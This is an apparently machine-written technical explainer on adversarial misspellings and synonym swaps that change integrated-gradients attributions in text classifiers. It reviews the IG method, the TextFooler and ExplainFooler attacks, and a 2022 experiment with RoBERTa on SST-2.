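# Adversarial Misspellings and Synonym Swaps Against Integrated-Gradient Explanations of Text Models

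## Integrated gradients and the two kinds of attack on text models

Integrated gradients (IG) explains individual predictions of a neural network by giving each part of the input a number, called its attribution, for how much it contributed to the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and applied it to images, molecules and text. For a text, each word gets an attribution, and software usually shows these as a saliency map, which is the text with each word coloured according to its attribution.

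Researchers have since also used word scores to choose which words to misspell or replace. Some of these edits are meant to change the model's prediction. Others are meant to change the saliency map while keeping the predicted label, so that a doctor reading the map would draw a different conclusion about why the model gave that label. If the map changes after a synonym swap, IG could be at fault, the model could have relied on different words, or the edit could have changed the meaning of the text. Most of the central experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and used classifiers that are very small by the standards of 2026. Word scores are still in use, however, and Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that researchers have recently adapted them to decoder-only language models, the type behind chatbots.

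### From words to class probabilities

A text classifier sorts texts into fixed classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which were whole words in older networks. BERT, a language model released by Google in 2018 and used in many of the experiments, works with subword tokens, which are pieces of words, so it often splits a rare or misspelled word into several tokens. A lookup table gives each token a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding, and the network computes one output per class from all the embeddings together. A final step scales these outputs into probabilities that sum to one, and the class with the highest probability is the predicted label.

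Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, write a text classifier as F(s) = f(E(s)), where E turns a text s into an embedding matrix with d numbers for each token, and f turns the matrix into class outputs. The division matters because a gradient measures how fast an output changes when one input number changes slightly, and no text lies one per cent of the way from "good" to "fine". Gradient methods therefore work on the numbers in the embedding matrix, and a later step converts the results into scores for words.

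### How integrated gradients scores a word

The plain gradient, the simplest method of this family, takes the slope of the output at the input itself. IG adds up slopes along a straight line that starts at a baseline, an input meant to carry no information, and ends at the actual input. Write xᵢ for one number of the input, x′ᵢ for the matching number of the baseline, and f for the output of the class in question. Then

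IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average slope with respect to xᵢ as α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the input). Multiplying it by the distance that xᵢ travels turns a slope into an amount of output. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁…ₘ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to approximate the integral to within about 5%, though a highly nonlinear translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

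For text, integrated gradients gives one score for each of the d numbers that represent a token, and the sum of those scores is the token's attribution. BERT-base represents each token with 768 numbers, so a 20-token review gets 15,360 scores, which are summed into 20 attributions. When a word spans several subword tokens, their attributions must also be combined. *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues, 2022) averages them. If a typo splits a word into three tokens, the word then receives a third of their combined score, so part of a change in the attribution map can come from the averaging alone.

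The user must also choose a baseline. For images, a black picture works well. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) recommend a vector of zeros for every token, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, though they concede that the all-zero input corresponds to no valid text. Other implementations use padding tokens, the filler that brings texts to equal length. Sundararajan and colleagues also advise picking a baseline where the output is close to zero. A two-class sentiment model cannot have outputs near zero for both classes, because its two probabilities sum to one. Its attributions therefore describe how the output differs from the model's output on a blank input.

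The case for IG rests on a set of axioms, three of which matter most here:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference in output between input and baseline.
- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. Completeness implies this.
- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every possible input get the same attributions, however they work inside.

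A simple function shows what the first two add to the plain gradient. Suppose a text has two words, each represented by one number, and the model computes f = min(1, x₁ + x₂). Either word alone can bring the output to its maximum of 1. The baseline (0, 0) has output 0, and the input (1, 1) has output 1. At the input, x₁ + x₂ is 2, so a slight change in either number doesn't affect the output, and the plain gradient is zero for both words. Along the line from baseline to input, both numbers equal α and the output is min(1, 2α). The slope with respect to each word is 1 until α reaches 0.5, and 0 after that. The average slope is 0.5, so IG gives each word a score of 0.5, and the two scores sum to 1, the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline.

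The same function shows why the number of steps matters. With m = 5, only the points at α = 0.2 and 0.4 fall on the slope, so each word gets 0.4 and the total is 0.8. This is 0.2 too low, a sign that more steps are needed. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the total in this way.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses an equivalent two-input example to show that removing one word at a time also fails. If either input drops to 0, the output is min(1, 0 + 1), which is still 1. A method that scores each word by how much the output changes when that word is deleted would therefore give both words a score of zero.

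None of the three axioms limits how far the attributions may move when the input changes slightly. Suppose an edit to the second word lowers x₂ from 1 to 0.5. The output stays at 1. The line now runs from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5), the sum reaches the ceiling at α = 2/3, and IG gives the first word 2/3 and the second 1/3. The first word's score rose from 0.50 to 0.67, although neither that word nor the output changed. Editing one word moves the end of the line, which changes the points where IG measures the slopes for all the other words. In this toy case the new scores fairly describe the new input, but this is much harder to judge in a network with millions of parameters. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not think of an experiment that separated the effects of altered data, a faulty model and a faulty attribution method.

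### Changing the label or changing the explanation

A prediction attack is a small edit meant to change the model's output. In an example from *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), replacing "film" with "films" in a review that begins "Skip the film" changed BERT's label from negative to positive. An explanation attack keeps the predicted label and tries to change the attributions as much as possible. In an example from Ivankay and colleagues, replacing "excitement" and "power" with "arousal" and "wattage" in a film review left the label unchanged, but the correlation between the IG maps before and after the edit was 0.18.

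The idea of an explanation attack came from work on images. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, posed it as an optimisation problem: find the pixel change that alters the saliency map most while staying below a fixed size and leaving the label unchanged. They could follow gradients through the space of images, but an attack on text has to search through actual words. Most text attacks rank the words by importance and then, starting from the top, look for a replacement for each.

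TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* by Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020), is the standard example of a prediction attack. It needs only the model's output probabilities. It first ranks the words by deleting each one in turn and measuring how far the probability of the correct label falls. If a deletion changes the predicted label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability to that word's score. It then removes stop words such as "the" from the ranking.

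In the second step, TextFooler takes the highest-ranked word and collects up to 50 of its nearest neighbours whose word vectors have a cosine similarity to it above 0.7. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech or that make the whole sentence's similarity to the original fall below a threshold. If any remaining candidate flips the label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it makes the swap that most lowers the correct label's probability and moves on to the next word. On IMDB film reviews, the attack cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing an average of 6.1% of the words.

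Jin and colleagues remark that an attacker with access to the model's internals could skip the deletions and use gradients to find the important words. A prediction attack can use IG for this step. When two words each suffice for the label, as in min(1, x₁ + x₂), a deletion test scores both as unimportant, while IG gives credit to both. It is unclear whether this helps in practice. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) cites a comparison in which gradient and deletion rankings worked about equally well, and gradients took less compute.

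An explanation attack can use the same two steps with a different score. Ivankay and colleagues' TextExplanationFooler ranks words by how much the saliency map changes when it blanks each one out. It then picks the replacement that alters the map most without changing the label.

### Where the replacement words come from

Atmakuri and colleagues took misspellings from the Birkbeck list, which records misspellings of more than 6,000 common words, such as "seens" for "scenes". For words not on the list, they imitated typing slips on a QWERTY keyboard, as in "astoumding". In both cases a reader can easily recover the intended word, but the tokenizer produces quite different tokens for the misspelling.

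Synonyms are harder to find automatically. WordNet, a lexical database, groups English words by sense, but a program that ignores a word's sense in context can choose from the wrong group. For example, Atmakuri and colleagues saw "last year's taxes" become "endure year's taxes". In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined 26,600 swaps by PWWS, a WordNet-based prediction attack, and found that 20.2% matched the sense of the original word and 75.4% belonged to another sense.

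A second source is a space of word vectors, where a program looks up a word's nearest neighbours. Ordinary word vectors place "fast" close to "slow" because they appear in similar sentences. Counter-fitted embeddings, which TextFooler and TextExplanationFooler both use, correct this by pulling synonyms together and pushing antonyms apart. These embeddings can produce good swaps, such as "resplendent" for "gorgeous", but Chiang and Lee counted only about 1.2 synonyms on average among a word's 30 nearest neighbours, and only 0.22 with the right sense.

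The third source is a masked language model, which is trained to fill in hidden words. The attacker hides a word and takes the model's top predictions as candidates. These fit the sentence, but the model's input does not include the original word, and an antonym often fits just as well. Chiang and Lee found that, of 30 candidates, on average 0.08 were synonyms with the right sense and 0.06 were antonyms. These counts somewhat understate how many candidates are acceptable, because any acceptable replacement missing from WordNet was counted under "others". Even so, most candidates are poor, and the quality of the final substitutions depends a good deal on the filters that follow.

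### Comparing two saliency maps

A prediction attack succeeds when the label flips, but for an explanation attack the experimenter must decide how to measure the difference between two attribution maps and how much difference counts as success. The table applies the common measures to an invented four-word text. Its attributions are (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0) before the edit and (0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.0) after it. Both maps sum to 0.9, since completeness requires equal sums if the outputs at the input and the baseline have not changed.

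| Measure | How it works | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Angle between the two lists of scores; 1 means the same proportions | 0.61 |
| Largest single difference (L∞) | Biggest change in any one word's score | 0.40 |
| Pearson correlation | Cosine similarity after subtracting each map's mean | 0.23 |
| Spearman correlation | Pearson correlation of the ranks instead of the scores | 0.80 |
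| Top-1 overlap | Whether the highest-scoring word is the same | 0 |
| Top-50% overlap | Share of the top half of the words that both maps have in common | 1.00 |

The same change looks total when measured by the top word, large by Pearson correlation, modest by Spearman correlation, and invisible by the overlap in the top half of the words. The result also depends on how each measure is computed. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) sets negative Spearman values to zero before averaging, so a fully reversed ranking counts the same as an unrelated one. Ghorbani and colleagues take absolute values, which removes the distinction between words that support a label and words that count against it, and then rescale each map to sum to one.

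Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, showed that an attack's measured success can depend heavily on the choice of similarity measure. They attacked LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. An attack succeeded if it brought the similarity of the two explanations below a threshold. On a set of short Twitter messages with a threshold of 50%, every attack succeeded under their version of Kendall's tau, which counts the positions where two rankings disagree. Under rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the list, 40% or fewer succeeded, depending on the weighting. LIME's explanations also vary from run to run because it samples the altered copies at random, and Burger and colleagues attribute much of the high success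 rate under Kendall's tau to this variation. IG has no random sampling, so the exact figures do not apply to it, but the measured success of attacks on IG still depends on the similarity measure.

A low correlation means little on its own because any edit changes the map somewhat, as the two-word example showed. Comparing the attack with a random control, in which a program makes the same number of permitted edits at random, shows how much of the change comes from the search.

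### Checking that the meaning survived

To check whether an edit preserves meaning, most attacks use a sentence encoder, usually Universal Sentence Encoder or S-BERT, which turns a whole sentence into one vector. They use the cosine similarity between the vectors of the original and edited texts as a proxy for similarity of meaning. A second check is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022) reports the relative increase in perplexity under the language model GPT-2. Perplexity reflects fluency more than meaning. A typo that any reader would correct can raise it sharply, while replacing "good" with "bad" may hardly affect it.

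Human ratings are the most direct test, but it matters what the raters are asked. Jin and colleagues asked whether the original and edited sentences were similar. Morris and colleagues objected that people may call two sentences similar just because they share most of their words. They instead asked raters whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed a minimum average of 4. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28. One edit that passed TextFooler's filters changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

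Morris and colleagues then raised the required similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added a grammar checker. The ratings rose to about 4, and TextFooler's success rate against BERT on IMDB reviews fell from 85.0% to 13.9%. Much of BERT's apparent weakness had come from edits that changed the meaning of the text. These figures are for prediction attacks, but explanation attacks use the same word vectors and sentence encoders, so their success rates may be inflated in the same way.

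### Stability, faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation attack directly measures stability, which is how little the attributions change when someone edits the text slightly and the predicted label stays the same. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Sun adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps its users reach their goals. A method can do well on one of these qualities and badly on another. For example, a method that gave every word the same score in every text would be perfectly stable but would reveal nothing about the model.

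*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) states the premise that connects stability with faithfulness, which it calls the prediction assumption. On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. If this is true, a method that gives very different explanations for similar inputs and outputs is unfaithful. Researchers disagree about whether the assumption holds for misspellings and synonym swaps. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against asking people to judge faithfulness, since someone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. An explanation that highlights "happy" in a positive review looks right to a reader whether or not the model used that word.

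They expect every explanation method to fail somewhere, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. A single counterexample is therefore easy to find and is weak evidence against a method. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input. For word edits, this means measuring failure rates over many texts.

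## The 2022 misspelling and synonym experiment

In a June 2022 paper, Atmakuri and colleagues, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and IBM Research, edited 872 film-review sentences in four ways and counted how often IG's attributions changed substantially while the classifier's label stayed the same. Misspellings had this effect in 86.0% of the sentences and synonym swaps in 67.1%, and they concluded that IG is not robust to either edit. Changing a word's inflection and deleting words had this effect much less often.

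The paper's abstract wrongly presents the work as the first attempt to evaluate the adversarial robustness of an explanation method. Ghorbani and colleagues had attacked explanations of image classifiers in 2017, and the paper cites them. The introduction limits the claim to text, but there was earlier work there too. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* introduced an attack called ExplainFooler in 2021. In spring 2022, Ivankay and colleagues, also at IBM Research, presented their attack on text explanations, and Yin, Shi and colleagues, in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, proposed stability as one criterion for judging such explanations. Atmakuri and colleagues contribute a comparison of four kinds of edit on one model, one dataset and one explanation method, and they call their experiments preliminary.

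### The model and the search

The classifier was RoBERTa-base, a retrained version of BERT that Facebook released in 2019. The developers of TextAttack, a software library for attacks on text models, had trained it further on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and published the resulting model. The 872 sentences are SST-2's validation set, which is separate from its training data. The model labelled 94.04% of them correctly.

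Atmakuri and colleagues computed IG with Captum, an open-source library of explanation methods. They don't report the baseline, the number of steps, or whether the attributions added up to the difference in output, as completeness requires. Some of the measured change could therefore come from a poor approximation of the integral, though the paper contains no evidence of this.

The attack is a greedy search, which means that it builds up an edit one word at a time and does not go back on earlier choices. It works as follows:

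1. Compute the attributions of the original sentence.
2. Apply the edit, such as a misspelling, to a candidate word.
3. Compute the attributions again and take their cosine similarity to the original ones.
4. Stop if the similarity has fallen below a threshold. Otherwise, go on to another word.

Throughout the experiment, the predicted label must not change, and the search may generally edit no more than 30% of the words, or three in a ten-word sentence. The stated limits do not require edits to preserve meaning, which the experiment measured separately with the sentence encoder S-BERT.

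To motivate the experiment, the paper compares "I am happy" with "I am not unhappy". The model called both positive. IG gave "happy" a very high score in the first sentence but gave "not" little or negative weight in the second, although the paper regards "not" as very important to the prediction. The paper did not test this by deleting "not" to see whether the label turned negative. A reader needs the word to understand the sentence, but the model may have reached the same label without it. Assuming that the model also needs the word confuses plausibility with faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned.

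### The four edits

The misspelling attack first replaces the word with the highest positive attribution, using a Birkbeck misspelling or a keyboard slip such as "astoumding". In "a sequence of ridiculous shoot-'em-up scenes", the attack changed "up" to "jp" and "scenes" to "seens". It did not change "ridiculous", although most readers would say it makes the review negative. The paper doesn't print the scores for this sentence, so it is unclear whether "ridiculous" had a low IG score or the attack used scores for the positive class.

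Some Birkbeck misspellings are much harder to read than "seens". According to Birkbeck's *Corpora of misspellings for download*, the list has 36,133 misspellings of 6,136 words, taken mostly from schoolchildren, university students and adult literacy students, and most of the originals were handwritten. Some entries are real English words, such as "omitted" for "admitted". Others look almost nothing like the intended word, such as "o" for "accordingly". The list has an average of about six misspellings per word, and Atmakuri and colleagues do not say how they chose among them. A limit on the number of changed letters would have removed the worst cases. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024), a later evaluation of text explanations, uses such a limit for its character-level edits, together with a sentence encoder.

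The experiment used counter-fitted embeddings to find synonyms, such as "resplendent" for "gorgeous". WordNet and BERT were dropped, although WordNet produced some good swaps, such as "stark" for "bleak". BERT's suggestions were often unrelated to the original word. Synonyms had to have a different lemma, or dictionary form, so "films" could not count as a synonym of "film".

The inflection attack changes the tense or number of a word but keeps its lemma. The software library LemmInflect generated the new forms. The deletion attack removes the words with the lowest attributions, on the assumption that they are not essential to the sentence.

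### What the edits did to the attributions

The table gives the full results. Its second column shows which words each attack chose, where the paper states this.

| Edit | Words chosen | Success | Label changed | Meaning changed | Average words edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | Highest attribution first | 86.0% | 4.3% | 8.5% | 1.8 |
| Synonym | Not stated | 67.1% | 9.0% | 5.6% | 1.6 |
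| Inflection | Not stated | 39.5% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.0 |
| Deletion | Lowest attribution | 32.1% | 5.5% | 5.0% | 3.0 |

The fourth column probably counts sentences in which an edit flipped the label, causing the attack to fail. The paper doesn't explain the column, which seems inconsistent with the rule that the label must not change. Synonym swaps flipped the label about twice as often as misspellings did, even though they changed slightly fewer words.

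After misspelling, most sentences had a cosine similarity of around 0.4 between the old and new attributions. The search stopped as soon as the similarity fell below a threshold of 0.5 or 0.6, so the last edit usually took it well below the threshold, and in many sentences a single misspelling changed the attributions substantially.

If S-BERT measures changes of meaning reliably, such changes explain only a small part of the result. Even if every sentence with a changed meaning was also a success, removing them all would leave success rates of 77.5% for misspellings and 61.5% for synonyms. A separate count for misspellings is consistent with this. In 705 of the 872 sentences (81%), the S-BERT similarity was above 0.7 and the attribution similarity was below 0.5.

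But S-BERT similarity is a rough measure of meaning, and the experiment used no human raters. The paper doesn't state what similarity score counts as a changed meaning in the table, and the 0.7 threshold in the separate count is lenient. Morris and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.98 before people agreed that attacks on predictions preserved the meaning, but they used a different encoder, so the two thresholds are not directly comparable.

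Misspellings are a special problem for this kind of check because sentence encoders also take subword tokens as input. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, added random errors to sentences and measured how well nine sentence encoders still agreed with human ratings of similarity. Dropping words made all nine worse at almost the same rate, but replacing characters made them worse at widely different rates. With 10% of the characters replaced, their fitted curves imply that the worst encoder keeps 42% of its original agreement and the best keeps 57%. An encoder's output can thus indicate a change of meaning where a reader sees only a typo, and a different encoder would give a different figure. The 8.5% in the table may therefore be too high, but it may also be too low if S-BERT failed to detect real-word errors such as "omitted" for "admitted".

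Deleting the single lowest-rated word succeeded in 7% of the sentences. Deleting two words succeeded in 65 of 755 sentences (8.6%). The paper doesn't explain the smaller total, though two deletions would break the 30% limit in any sentence of six words or fewer. With the greedy search and a threshold of 0.5, the success rate rose to 32%. The paper compares edits with and without the search only for deletions, and this comparison doesn't isolate the search's effect because the search deleted three words on average. A random control like the one in the ExplainFooler experiments would have held the number of edits constant.

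### Edit type and target

In the table, the misspelling attack disturbed IG more than the deletion attack, but the two attacks also targeted different words. The misspelling attack changed the word that IG rated highest, while the deletion attack removed the words that it rated lowest. Atmakuri and colleagues partly attribute the difference to the type of edit and call IG largely robust to deletion, but they also suggest that deletion had little effect because the deleted words mattered so little. The experiment does not show how much of the gap between 86.0% and 32.1% comes from the type of edit and how much from the choice of word.

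A small calculation shows how large the effect of the target can be. Take a four-word text with attributions (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), and suppose that an edit lowers the first score to 0.05 and leaves the others unchanged. The cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching scores, divided by the lengths of the two lists as vectors:

(0.9 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.1 × 0.1) / (√0.84 × √0.0325) = 0.075 / 0.165 ≈ 0.45

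This counts as a success at either threshold. If the edit instead removes one of the weak words, so that its score drops from 0.1 to 0, the similarity is 0.99 and the attack fails. Cosine similarity gives most weight to the largest scores, so an attack that starts with the highest-scoring word has a large advantage whatever it does to that word.

The advantage is smaller when the attribution is spread over several words. With scores of (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), reducing the first word's score to zero leaves a similarity of 0.71, and the attack has to edit a second word or fail. The success rate therefore also depends on how concentrated the original attributions were. A classifier that relies on one strong adjective per review will look less stable than one that relies on several words, even if IG is equally accurate for both.

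A fairer comparison would apply every edit to the same words. It would be easy to misspell the lowest-rated word and compare the success rate with the 7% for deleting it, which would isolate the effect of the edit. Deleting the highest-rated word is harder to use as a comparison because removing a word like "gorgeous" or "astounding" often changes a review's meaning. It is unclear from the paper how the search picked its candidates for synonyms and inflections, so their places in the ranking are also hard to interpret. Synonyms did better than inflections with fewer edits, perhaps because a change of tense or number leaves most of a word's meaning and spelling in place, as the authors suggest, or because the two attacks changed different words.

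### When an accurate explanation counts as a failure

The calculation above also raises a problem for the success rule. Suppose the classifier cannot recognize the misspelled first word, but the other three words are enough to keep the label. An accurate explanation should then give the first word a low score, because it contributes almost nothing. The similarity falls to 0.45, so the attack counts as a success even though the explanation was correct before and after the misspelling.

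In that example, the scores add up to 1.2 before the edit and 0.35 after it. By completeness, the model's output for the class must have dropped by the same amount, which can happen without changing the label as long as that class still has the higher output. If the output did not drop, the missing 0.85 must be added to the other words' scores. Splitting it evenly raises each of them to about 0.38 and lowers the similarity further, to 0.26. Atmakuri and colleagues similarly suggest that after the attack misspells the top word, its attribution may pass to the other words. They treat this as evidence that IG is not robust, but the model could equally have started relying more on those words, and a similarity score cannot show which happened.

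The paper defines an attack as successful if the label stays the same and Score(E, E′) > θ, where E and E′ are the attributions before and after the edit and Score is either their L∞ distance or their cosine similarity. This rule works for distance but is backwards for cosine similarity, because unchanged attributions have a similarity of 1 and would count as the greatest success. The rest of the paper treats low similarity as success, so this looks like a slip in the formula that did not affect the counts.

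The similarity threshold matters more. The paper uses 0.6 in its discussion of misspellings, and 0.5 for the deletion search and the count of 705 sentences. The table doesn't give a threshold for each row, but the misspelling row can be checked roughly. Its 86.0% success rate corresponds to 750 sentences. About 770 sentences had a similarity below 0.6, and at most about 37 of them could have been excluded because their label changed, which leaves between 733 and 770. The 86.0% is therefore consistent with a threshold of 0.6, while the 32.1% for deletion seems to rest on the stricter 0.5. Using the same threshold for both would not close the gap, since at least 705 misspelled sentences had a similarity below 0.5.

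### How a misspelling changes the tokens

A misspelled word is rarely in the tokenizer's vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits it into shorter pieces that are. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "young", which is one token. Inserting an "e" makes it "youneg", which the tokenizer splits into "you" and "neg".

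Tao and colleagues measured this effect by counting how many tokens differ between the clean and the damaged text. At the same error rate, replacing characters changed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as dropping words. Part of this difference comes from how they define the error rate, since replacing 10% of characters damages about 40% of five-letter words, while dropping 10% of words affects only 10% of them. But damaging a word also introduces new tokens, whereas dropping one leaves the remaining tokens unchanged. Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, simulated typing errors in SST-2, the dataset used in the 2022 experiment, and found that four typos per ten words made BERT's input 29.8% longer.

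With the new tokens, IG's straight path ends at the embeddings of "you" and "neg" instead of "young", and the baseline needs an extra position to match the longer input. Every later word also shifts by one position. As in the two-word example, these changes can alter the scores of unedited words.

Averaging the scores of the pieces changes the map further. Atmakuri and colleagues mention averaging only for deletion, but presumably did the same for misspellings. In the four-word example, suppose the attributions of the first word's pieces still add up to 0.9. With two pieces, the word's average is 0.45 and the similarity to the original map is 0.98. With three, they are 0.3 and 0.94. Averaging alone would bring the similarity below 0.6 only if the typo broke the word into at least eleven pieces, so it is unlikely to explain most of the 86.0%.

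Averaging can, however, make a moderate change count as a success. Suppose the combined attribution of three pieces really falls, from 0.9 to 0.24. Summing gives the word 0.24 and a similarity of 0.91, well short of success. Averaging gives the word 0.08 and a similarity of 0.58, which counts as a success at the 0.6 threshold. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) avoids this problem by summing the scores of a word's tokens. It uses SHAP, another method whose attributions add up to the model's output relative to a reference value, and notes that summing preserves this property. Summing also preserves completeness for IG's word scores, while averaging generally doesn't.

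For each misspelled text, Tsuji and colleagues built a control with correct spelling and the same number of tokens. The control for "a / you / neg / swan" was "a / y / oung / swan". Running IG on the clean text, the control and the misspelled text would show how much of the change comes from the extra tokens and how much from the wrong letters.

### Misspelled words in newer language models

Whether the attributions should change depends on whether the model can still recognise the misspelled word. Research from 2024 to 2026 has studied this directly, mostly in decoder-only language models.

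Misspellings usually leave the predicted label unchanged. Tang and colleagues tested RoBERTa on SST-2, a setting close to that of the 2022 experiment. Its accuracy was 93.9% on clean sentences, 91.6% with one typo per ten words and 86.1% with four. The typos were placed in random words, with longer words more likely to be chosen, and the model had not been trained on misspelled text. BERT's accuracy fell much further, from 92.3% to 73.5%, so results for one small classifier may not carry over to another, even one of the same design.

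The same study includes PIXEL, a model that reads text as an image and so has no subword tokens to break up. At the highest typo rate, PIXEL lost 3.5% of its clean accuracy on SST-2, compared with 20.4% for BERT. This suggests that subword splitting causes some of BERT's loss, but PIXEL also differs from BERT in its architecture and training, and it was less accurate on clean text (85.5%).

Larger models seem to change their answers less often. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), typos in 20% of the characters flipped 16.0% of decisions by a model with 0.8 billion parameters and 6.0% by one with 9 billion. The models came from different families, so size may not be the only cause. The smaller model changed at most 3% of its decisions on medical case descriptions, because enough clinical clues remained readable. In such texts, a model can lose one word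 and reach the same answer from the others. An accurate saliency map would then change while the label stayed the same, as in the four-word example.

The effect of typos also depends on the task and the kind of typo. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open models in up to 12 languages. Typos did the most harm to mathematical reasoning and text generation, and less to language inference, a classification task. Realistic typing slips did less harm than arbitrary letter changes, possibly because the models' training data included real typos. Atmakuri and colleagues pool keyboard slips with Birkbeck's mostly handwritten errors, so their 86.0% may hide a difference between the two.

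In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token and broke them up, either by splitting the correct spelling or by adding a typo. They then checked, layer by layer, whether the model's internal vector at the word's last token was closest to the vector of the original word. In the best layer, it was for over 80% of the correctly spelled words but only about 40% of the misspelled ones, so the wrong letters did more damage than the splitting alone.

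How the model combines the pieces of a word is clearest for correctly spelled words. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the process in Llama 2 7B by copying internal activations from one run of the model into another. In an early layer, attention carries information from the first piece of a word to the last, and the next part of the layer combines the two into a representation of the whole word. The result depends on where the word is split. When the researchers split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", the model continued the text almost as if the word were whole, but when they split it into "advance" and "d", the model seemed to treat the "d" as the start of a new word. Two misspellings that look equally mild to a reader could therefore have very different effects.

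In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fed models correctly spelled text one character at a time. On a set of easy science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell by only 3.5 percentage points, while Llama 3.2 3B's fell by 35.8. The models recovered whole words from the characters, and removing those words from the early layers sharply reduced accuracy, which shows that the models needed them to answer.

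The account is less settled for real typos. Tsuji and colleagues asked models to name the word for a definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". They used gradients to find the most important word in each definition and put a typo in it, a choice of target that resembles the 2022 misspelling attack. On definitions that each model had answered correctly, one typo lowered accuracy to 86% for Gemma 2 2B and to 95% for the 27-billion-parameter version. They also identified neurons that responded more to typos than to clean or split text. Switching off the top 0.5% of these lowered the 2B model's accuracy from 86% to 73% on text with typos, but also from 100% to 84% on clean text, so the neurons do more than repair typos.

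Researchers also disagree about how much the rest of the sentence helps models interpret a misspelled word. Tsuji and colleagues think typo neurons in the middle layers draw on the wider context. *Word Form Matters* (2025) found that context has very little effect on how well models restore words with scrambled letters, and that the models rely mainly on the word's form. Scrambling keeps all of a word's letters, but a typo may not, which could account for some of the difference.

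These findings suggest a better test of IG than counting changed maps. A researcher could misspell the top word in many sentences, use the method of Kaplan and colleagues to see whether the model recovered it, and compare the attributions where it did with those where it didn't. If the model recovered the word and most of the word's IG score still moved elsewhere, that would be evidence against IG. If the large changes occurred mainly where recovery failed, they would reflect a real loss of information. The researcher would have to adapt the method for RoBERTa, which reads a sentence in both directions and so doesn't have to gather a word's meaning at its last token.

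## ExplainFooler, a test of searched word swaps against random ones

Atmakuri and colleagues left out a random control, but Sinha, Chen and colleagues at the University of Virginia had included one seven months earlier in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*. Their attack, ExplainFooler, replaces words with near-synonyms and picks the version whose attributions differ most from the original's while keeping the predicted label. They tested it on film-review sentences with DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT. With fewer than 10% of the words replaced, the rank correlation between the old and new IG maps averaged 0.65, compared with 0.80 when the replacements were picked at random. Random swaps therefore account for more than half of the drop from a perfect correlation of 1, and the search accounts for the rest.

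### How ExplainFooler picks its swaps

ExplainFooler takes its word ranking and most of its filters from TextFooler, the prediction attack. It works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and rank the words by how much the model's prediction changes.
2. Take the highest-ranked word and try its 50 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings.
3. Discard every version that breaks a constraint or changes the predicted label.
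4. Compute the attributions of each remaining version and measure how far they are from the original attributions.
5. Keep the version with the largest difference and move on to the next word, stopping at half of the words.

The constraints forbid changing stop words or changing the same word twice. A replacement must be the same part of speech as the original word and lie within a set distance of it. The original and changed texts must also have a Universal Sentence Encoder cosine similarity of at least 0.5, a much looser threshold than the 0.98 that Morris and colleagues settled on.

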